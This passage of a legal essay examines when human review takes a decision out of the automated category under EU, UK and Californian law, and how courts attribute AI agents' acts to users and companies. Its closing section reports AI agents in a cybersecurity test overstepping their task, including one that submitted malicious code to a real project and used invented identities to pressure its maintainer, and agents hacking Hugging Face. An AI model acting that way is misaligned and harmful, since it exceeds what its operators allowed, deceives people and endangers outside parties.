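Since the *Morgan* cases, courts have presumed that an official who signs a decision has considered it, and they seldom let anyone question the official about it. But this presumption exists largely to spare officials from interrogation, and other evidence can rebut it. Software makes such evidence easier to find. Cigna's own spreadsheets recorded how many denials each doctor handled, while nobody timed Wallace as he read the briefs. Companies also lack the protection from questioning that Wallace eventually won, and the patients' lawyers have already questioned Cigna witnesses under oath.

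Cigna could better object that people can decide many cases at once. A doctor who adopts a rule that a certain test is unnecessary for a certain condition has arguably decided every claim that fits the rule, and the later clicks only carry out that decision. This argument is strong if the rule leaves nothing to judge in the individual case, but weak if a contract or statute promises each patient a clinician's judgement, as SB 1120 now does. It also matters who adopted the rule, because a doctor who merely signs denials under someone else's list has not made even the general decision.

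Real consideration does not guarantee a good answer either. Cigna used PxDx to deny Nick van Terheyden payment for a $350 vitamin D test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and seems to have made a decision in the full sense, but a poor one. The doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer eventually found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

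The other half of the claim, that a signature makes the signer answerable, is weaker than it looks. The tax office did not have to honour its letter to Pintarich, even though the letter carried the Deputy Commissioner's name and the court gave no weight to the missing handwritten signature. If Celantano had read the letter and sent it anyway, the office would have had a much harder time arguing that he had reached no conclusion about the interest. The majority's rule therefore gives an agency a better defence when its staff do not read what they send.

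## How much human involvement takes a decision out of the automated category

Under European data protection law, unlike in *Pintarich*, an organisation is usually worse off if its staff do not read what they send. A decision that no person has really considered counts as automated, and stricter rules apply to automated decisions than to human ones.

### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes the right. The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may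 automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Even then, the organisation owes the person more than it would after a human decision. It must disclose that it decides automatically and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

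Under the EU privacy regulators' guidance, a decision can be "solely" automated even when an employee takes part. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) treats a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies a computer's profiles "without any actual influence on the result". A reviewer's involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A single click by an employee, which was enough in *Glasser*, is not enough under the guidelines, because the rules on solely automated decisions would then be easy to avoid.

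*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests that a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which information matters. Software might flag an unusually large sum as fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or rate a warehouse worker as a poor performer for clocking in late after a dentist's appointment. A person could spot either mistake, but only with access to the right facts.

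The draft also includes a hypothetical case in which a claims handler's employer tells reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. Those reviewers can approve any single claim but not every claim that deserves approval. The regulator adds that people have biases too, so more human judgement does not always make a decision better. When it released the final guidance in July 2025, the regulator warned in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that time pressure or an unclear system can affect a reviewer's decision.

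### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's review team met this standard. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber closed their accounts. The drivers asked for information about these decisions and then sued. Uber said that specialists had investigated each case under internal protocols, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated anyone. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making*.

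The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that Uber said its risk team in Krakow had investigated every case by hand, but nobody had heard the drivers' side. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, then used those conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent. Because Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", the decisions counted as solely automated.

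According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but the fourth had not sufficiently shown that its refusal was wrong.

The appeal court found that Uber had failed to prove that the work of the employees in Krakow mattered, though it did not find that they had never looked at the cases. The lower court had relied on Uber's description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence of its effect. It did not give Uber the benefit of the doubt that American courts have given officials since the *Morgan* cases.

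The missing conversations were not conclusive on their own. Two trained investigators could find obvious fraud by comparing a driver's trips with location data, without telephoning anyone. But Uber would then have needed other evidence that its team made a difference, such as records of drivers whom the software had flagged and the team had cleared.

The judgment was one of three linked rulings, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court explains. Another concerned the rival company Ola, whose drivers wanted to know about their "fraud probability scores" and how the app assigned rides. The court treated both the scores and the assignment of rides as automated decisions.

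In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty so far under the GDPR. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed. The fine covers temporary blocks on drivers for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that all of these blocks involved a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that its policies include human review. If the Dutch regulator is right about the facts, this case was simpler than the one about the Krakow team, because the regulator had no reviewer's work to assess.

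### When the score is the decision

Uber employed its own reviewers, but often one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

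In December 2023 the CJEU ruled against SCHUFA, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a significant effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the scores automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when they received a low score. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies the remaining requirement, that the score be a "decision", as the least clear. The GDPR does not define the word, but according to its preamble a decision "may include a measure", and the Court of Justice considered this broad enough to cover a score.

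The court also reasoned that OQ could be left without an explanation of her score if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain it but generally could not, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA objected that any harm comes from the lender's independent decision. This objection is good when a lender treats the score as one fact among several, but poor when a low score nearly always leads to refusal. The CJEU did not check which was true of OQ's lender. The German court's question already assumed that lenders draw strongly on the scores. A scoring company can still argue that its own customers do not.

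The refusal rate is also imperfect evidence. A careful banker who reads every file might still turn down almost everyone with a low score, because the scores are accurate. That banker's refusal rate could be identical to that of a banker who copies the score without reading anything.

SCHUFA's duties now depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could count as a decision when one bank receives it but only as information when another does. A large agency can ask its customers about this use or set conditions in its contracts, but a small supplier may find that hard.

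Texas law specifies who operates a self-driving car, so the remote assistant in the Austin school bus incident did not become the driver by supplying the decisive answer. The ruling seems at odds with that outcome, but the GDPR leaves "decision" undefined. The court was therefore free to consider the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing.

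SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful in these circumstances unless an exception applies. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether German law authorises the scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. According to PPC Land, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual scores.

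### Britain loosens the rule and the EU hesitates

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU regulators had already read roughly this test into the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify kinds of involvement that do or do not count.

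The test for whether a decision counts as automated has changed less than the rules that apply when it does. Since 5 February 2026 (the date given in Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), British organisations have been free to automate many significant decisions that Article 22 would have banned. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

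The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. For a decision not to count as automated, a person's involvement must be active and genuine, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final version was expected later in 2026, with a statutory code to follow.

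After dealing with more than 30 employers, the ICO found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

The EU had not amended Article 22 as of August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have listed the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and let them do so even where a human could decide instead. Under the 2017 guidelines, by contrast, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists.

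EU governments then circulated a draft compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). It appears to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that had opposed the Commission's plan. The dispute is about when organisations may automate a decision, not how much a person must do to stop it counting as automated.

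### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. The second phrase means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes three conditions for human involvement, all of which the reviewer must meet:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
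2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a business has such a reviewer, its tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, from 1 January 2027, it must give people notice when it uses the tool for significant decisions, let them opt out in some situations, and tell them on request how it used the tool.

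An earlier draft from California's privacy agency, the CPPA, also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making. That draft could have covered a score that an employee relied on heavily, even if the employee was thoughtful. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism.

It also deleted the references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The CPPA replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, whatever a company calls it. That seems to matter because companies can dispute the label, as Cigna did when it insisted that PxDx is not an "algorithm".

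### A caseworker under four tests

Suppose Leila is a caseworker at a private housing company with tenants in the EU, Britain and California. Software from an outside supplier scores each application and recommends refusing those with low scores. Leila confirms 300 recommended refusals a day, which gives her 96 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. She may overrule any of them but almost never does. Her screen shows the applicant's name and score but no reasons, and nobody has taught her what the score means.

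The table gives the likely answers as the facts change one at a time, assuming that each law applies to the company and that losing a home is serious enough to count. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row removes Leila's power to accept anyone the software rejects.

| Facts | EU: is the refusal solely automated? | EU: is the supplier's score itself a decision? | UK: is the refusal solely automated? | California: do the rules on automated decisions apply? |
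|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leila handles 30 cases a day instead of 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She receives each applicant's full file and weighs it, but still nearly always agrees | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| The company teaches her to interpret the score | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | No |
| She starts accepting a third of low-scoring applicants | No | Probably not | No | No |
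| The company removes her power to overrule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cutting the caseload alone changes nothing, because Leila has 16 minutes for each case but still sees only a name and a number. Giving her the file makes the first real difference, because she can now notice something the software missed. In the EU, the company would also need evidence that she weighs the file, or it could end up in Uber's position.

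California's answer changes one row later because its first condition explicitly requires the reviewer to understand the output. European regulators ask that the reviewer be competent to change the decision, and Leila may be if she can assess an application on its merits and ignore the score. A Californian company could therefore fail the test even with an excellent caseworker, if she hasn't been trained to understand the score.

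The supplier's position is the last to change as human involvement increases. Even when Leila reads every file carefully, a low score still leads to refusal nearly every time, so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* probably still applies. In that case, the housing company has made a human decision and the supplier an automated one about the same applicant. This combination is useful, though it seems strange, because only the supplier can explain the score. If the housing company had built the software itself, there would be less reason to treat the score as a separate decision, because the same company would deal with the applicant and be able to explain the score.

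The order of the changes matters too. If Leila had received the files and the training but still had 300 cases a day, she would have had 96 seconds to read each file. That is 80 times as long as Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on a denial, but not long for a complicated application. None of the tests sets a minimum time, so a court would have to consider what the files contain and what she did with them.

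The company could also send refusals automatically and let Leila correct them afterwards. Under the ICO's draft guidance, her correction would come too late, because the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, similarly said of Uber that a human should have looked first. California's wording leaves more room for argument, since a reviewer there may have authority to "make or change" a decision.

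### The incentive to add a reviewer

These rules, unlike the ban on recorded voices, depend on how much a human is involved, so a company can change its legal position by hiring someone. According to the National Law Review, a California business with enough human involvement can use the same tool without taking on the extra duties.

If the law counted Leila's clicks as human involvement, employing one person would take 300 applicants a day out of the rules on automated decisions. Those applicants could be worse off than under full automation. In the EU, an applicant refused by a lawful automated system can usually demand an explanation and a human review, but Leila's applicants could demand neither under Article 22, because a human has supposedly considered their cases already. Other duties might remain, including the separate oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, but the applicants would have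 lost the most direct way to challenge a refusal.

The tests have to examine what the reviewer does. If the law required only that a reviewer exist, companies would have every reason to employ the cheapest and fastest one. A company that responds to the stricter test by giving its reviewer the files, training, time and real authority also avoids the rules on automated decisions, but its applicants get a meaningful human review.

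The drawback of this approach is that a company cannot be sure in advance how much human involvement will be enough. Judges applying Article 22 must decide this question of degree, which the US Supreme Court declined to take on in *Duguid*. Requiring the company to prove its case, as the Amsterdam court did, makes the question more manageable because the company designs the review, sets the caseload and keeps the records, while a rejected applicant sees only the refusal.

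Legislators can also reduce what companies gain by presenting an automated decision as a human one. Britain has done this by permitting more automated decisions, but people there have lost the protection of a ban. California's abandoned draft would have covered tools that strongly influence human decisions, but it would have meant regulating many more tools. The most promising model may be the one in *SCHUFA*, where the right to an explanation attaches to the score, so a scoring company cannot avoid the duty to explain by pointing to a caseworker who receives the score and clicks to confirm.

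## Acting through an AI agent: user, company and developer

A caseworker like Leila at least sees each applicant's name before the refusal goes out, but someone who uses an AI agent may learn only afterwards that it placed an order or sent a message, and may never have chosen that particular act. The law still usually attributes the act to a person or company, and courts have done so in contract disputes for more than fifty years.

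### Contracts that nobody read

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver had an accident after his car insurance had lapsed. He then paid a premium, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm argued that the computer's mistake should not bind it, but a federal appeals court disagreed. "If the computer does not think like a man," the judges wrote, "it is man's fault." The court treated the computer's errors as the staff's errors because the computer had only followed their directions.

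This reasoning works less well if nobody made an error. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every American state except New York has adopted, removes the need to find one. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, the drafters' official comments treat it as a tool and make the person who uses it generally responsible for the results. The comments also anticipate programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition to them.

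Suppose Noor owns a café and tells an AI agent to reorder coffee beans. She usually buys 5 bags, but the agent orders 500, and the wholesaler's software accepts. Under section 14, a contract can form even though no human on either side looked at the order. The Act lets individuals undo some of their own errors, such as a mistyped quantity, if the seller's software gave them no chance to correct them. But Noor didn't mistype anything, so she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps her mainly if the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

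If the agent had shown Noor the order and she had tapped "approve" without reading it, her position would be worse, because people are generally bound by what they sign. An unread approval did not help Cigna, because its plans promised patients a doctor's judgement. Noor owes the wholesaler no such careful thought, and contract law protects people who rely on what she appears to have agreed to.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that countries can enact, covers orders like Noor's. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the wholesaler cannot rely on the order if Noor could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she didn't expect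 it. For a café that always buys 5 bags, an order for 500 may well meet both conditions, while an order for 8 probably meets neither.

### Whose knowledge counts

It is harder to say what the wholesaler knew if it was also using software. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute between a cryptocurrency exchange and a company that traded on it.

Quoine ran the exchange and used its own program to keep it supplied with buy and sell orders. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped that program from working properly, leaving the exchange short of orders. The exchange then automatically began to close the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, by buying the currency ether for them at whatever price was on offer. The offers came from B2C2's software. One of B2C2's founders, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it with a fallback price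 of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, for use when it lacked enough market data. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. That argument normally succeeds only if the other side knew of the mistake, but no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. By four votes to one, the court looked to what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and had meant to profit from that. It found that he had not, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its own agreement by cancelling the trades. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about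 the terms of the trades.

The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning about the trades. Anyone who saw the price would have realised immediately that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits software that does exactly what a programmer wrote. Boonen had typed the number 10, so a court could ask what he had in mind, but nobody types in the prices that a modern AI agent offers. If courts looked only at what its developers knew, they would nearly always find that the developers had never thought about the trade, and a company could keep windfalls that no honest human trader could keep. The tax office gained a similar advantage in *Pintarich* because its officer had not read the letter. UNCITRAL's test partly avoids this problem because it also covers what the party could reasonably be expected to have known. A wholesaler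 who lets software accept every order, however odd, could still lose to Noor.

### The airline's chatbot

Air Canada went further than State Farm and seemed to suggest that its software was responsible for itself. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But according to a page linked in the same answer, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim.

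In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him about CA$812, including interest and fees.

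The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was much simpler than an AI agent that can book flights. The tribunal also based its decision on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence, but the defence would have been that the airline took care, not that the chatbot was responsible.

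### Who makes the copy

Moffatt only asked a question, but sometimes the user has done something wrong. In such cases, American copyright law applies the volitional-conduct test. Under this test, a person directly infringes copyright only by doing something that causes the copying, and owning a machine that others use is not enough.

The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008). The cable company Cablevision offered customers a video recorder kept on its own premises. When a customer chose a programme and pressed a button, Cablevision's computers stored a copy for that customer. Film and television companies argued that Cablevision was making the copies, but a federal appeals court held that the customer was. The judges compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers. If a customer asks an employee to copy a book, the employee makes the copy, but if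 the customer presses the button, the customer makes it, because the machine "automatically obeys commands".

Aereo tried to build a business on this reasoning. It rented subscribers tiny individual antennas in its warehouse and streamed broadcast television to them over the internet, starting only when a subscriber chose a programme. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Aereo itself performed the programmes to the public. Congress had amended the law in 1976 to cover cable companies that retransmitted broadcasts, and the Court found Aereo very similar to them. It did not consider the subscriber's click an important difference. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volitional-conduct test and found that the subscribers made the choices.

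The two cases involved different rights, copying and public performance, so *Aereo* did not overrule *Cablevision*. The majority also said that a user's involvement could matter in other cases. But *Aereo* shows that a company cannot always avoid liability by designing a system so that the customer takes the final step.

Prompting a chatbot is less like pressing a button than either of those examples. Cablevision's customers knew which programme they would get, but a person who asks a chatbot for a sad song about the sea cannot know whether the answer will copy someone's lyrics.

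In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to users' prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when given simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users produce the outputs and should answer for them. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, built and trained the models, and run the service, and the models contained the lyrics. It found the prompts too simple to make the users the source of the outputs. The court also held that storing the lyrics in the models was itself copying.

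This is persuasive for the requests that GEMA used, because a person who asks for the words of a song contributes only its title. It would be less persuasive if someone had spent an hour writing prompts to get a model to reproduce a text that it normally would not output. The judges emphasized that the prompts were simple, so a court could decide that case differently. The ruling was open to appeal, and it does not apply the American test. An American court could compare the user to Cablevision's customer, who also supplied little more than a title. But Cablevision's recorder copied programs as they were broadcast, and only at the customer's request, while OpenAI had put the lyrics into the model before any user asked for them.

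### Credit and blame

People who write prompts also seek copyright in the outputs. The US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors of an output. The Office gave an image generator a detailed prompt for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system filled these in. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office thought that revising the prompt many times would not change its conclusion, because the user would be trying again rather than controlling the result. People can still hold copyright in the parts they write or draw themselves, and in their creative selection or editing of outputs.

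The law sometimes requires more control for credit than for blame, but this isn't a general principle. Noor may have to pay for 500 bags of coffee that she never chose, but she would probably own no copyright in a poster that the same agent designed from her prompt. If she put the poster up and it copied another artist's work, she could be liable for displaying it. However, a tourist usually owns the copyright in a snapshot, although the camera handles most of the process, and a prosecutor who accuses someone of fraud has to prove far more than the press of a button. Copyright rewards a person's own expression, so it depends on control over that expression. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) proposes a similar ethical test, under which authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps the person performs. Contract law, by contrast,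 has to protect the wholesaler, who cannot see Noor's reasons.

### An agent in someone else's shop

Noor might also send her agent into a shop that doesn't want it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can find and buy things for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, and sued in November 2025 when Perplexity didn't. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also used a similar California law.

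An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a company's permission to enter even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney concluded that Amazon would probably win. She found that Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever the user had permitted, and ordered Perplexity to stop, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

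On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. Judge Chesney had considered whose permission counted, but the appeals judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their answer that, when someone gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Amazon's ban on access by Perplexity therefore did not matter, because Perplexity had probably not accessed them.

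The judges had found the case difficult. At the hearing, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter, and said that much depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The facts give Tung's analogy some support. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The steps toward the user's goal therefore come from Perplexity's servers. A worker who steered and braked a car remotely in this way would be driving it. But the hacking law is about entering computers, and the browser that enters Amazon's computers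 is on the user's machine. The EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, agrees with the court that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

The difference between Comet and Power Ventures may therefore depend on where the software runs and how it connects. A company whose own servers logged in to Amazon with a customer's password would look much more like Power Ventures, although the customer might notice no difference. In *Aereo* the Supreme Court gave little weight to such technical details. The Ninth Circuit had more reason to consider them, because to apply a law on access to computers, a court must identify which computer is gaining access and for whom.

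The ruling protects developers, but it may expose users. If the agent's access counts as the user's, then presumably this includes access the user had no right to. Someone Amazon had banned could not lawfully get back in by sending Comet. It is also unclear whose access it is when an agent enters a system the user never mentioned. For example, a shopper who asks for running shoes has sent the assistant to the shop but hasn't told it to open the shop's payroll records.

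The case is not over. The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two claims. It sent the case back for further proceedings, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

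### The vendor as the employer's agent

Perplexity benefited from the view that its product was the user's tool. Workday, which sells software for managing job applications, has tried a similar argument with less success. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

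American laws against job discrimination apply mainly to employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on that basis, although Workday was not itself hiring anyone. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting some candidates and passing others on, which their own staff used to do. Lin distinguished this from software that only applies criteria an employer has set. She said that treating software and human decision-makers differently could "gut" the discrimination laws.

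The agent in this case is the company Workday, not its software. That makes Lin's theory more conventional than it may seem, since a recruitment firm that rejected older people's applications by hand could also be an employer's agent. The theory also helps applicants. Without it, Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers, most of which probably could not explain how the software had ranked him. The woman whom SCHUFA scored had the same difficulty with her bank.

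Workday's best reply is that employers configure the software and decide whom to hire. If the evidence shows that a particular employer set the criteria and Workday's system only applied them, Lin's distinction would favour Workday. The answer could differ between employers, just as SCHUFA's duties depend on how each bank uses its score.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, so other applicants aged 40 and over could be invited to join. Lin did not decide at that stage whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

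The two companies' cases can be reconciled because they involve different laws. The hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer, so once the Ninth Circuit had decided that the user was the one gaining access, it had no reason to look beyond the user. Discrimination law expressly covers agents, and it would be easy to evade if employers could escape it by buying software. Even if Workday were liable, an employer that used a discriminatory tool would still be liable for its own hiring.

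### When "the AI did it" is no defence

California's AB 316 bars developers and users of an AI system, including businesses that use a developer's product, from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law would have ruled out Air Canada's argument from the outset.

It leaves other defences available. A defendant may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may still argue that someone else was at fault. Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to reply to online reviews, and the agent publishes an unhappy guest's home address. The hotel cannot deny responsibility on the ground that the agent acted by itself. But it can argue that it had tested the agent carefully, had as far as it knew blocked the agent's access to addresses, and could not have foreseen what happened.

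Much of the same evidence could support both arguments, so courts will have to separate them. A lawyer who says that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour is describing its autonomy in different words. The distinction still has some value because it shifts attention to what the hotel knew and did. The agent's unpredictability can also count against the hotel, since a business has more reason to take precautions when it gives an unpredictable system access to guests' records.

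AB 316 matters less when a claim does not depend on fault. The wholesaler who wants payment for 500 bags of coffee does not need it, because contract law already attributes the order to Noor.

### The July 2026 incident

These rules are harder to apply when an agent does something that its user did not ask for or imagine. That happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models. AISI was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them access to the real internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous behaviour.

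According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

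Nobody at AISI or Anthropic chose to deceive the maintainer. Contract law would still point to AISI, which had put the agent to work, and that seems the best starting point here too. Anthropic made the model, but AISI chose the task, opened the internet connection and started each run. The rules don't fit exactly, because UNCITRAL attributes an action to the person who uses a system "for that purpose", and AISI was using this one to solve a puzzle on a simulated network. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is also about tasks that a user gives an agent on a particular site. A court that read these rules narrowly could find that no one legally made the approach to the maintainer, but outsiders would then have less protection the further an agent strayed from its instructions.

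#### Crimes that need a guilty mind

Attributing the act to AISI would not make it a criminal. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 generally requires that the person knew the access or interference was unauthorised, and no human knew what the agent was doing until the alarm. American law has a similar requirement. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former senior cybercrime lawyer at the Department of Justice, would not look to current hacking law in such cases.

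Johnson's main example is a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that accounts of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds a human mind, which is the element prosecutors would be unable to prove.

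Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer in Johnson's article, argues that companies can claim ignorance only once, because after several incidents they know what their agents can do. That is a strong argument that a company was reckless or negligent. It is weaker under a law that requires knowledge of the particular access, because a company may know that one run in ten could go wrong without knowing that a given run has.

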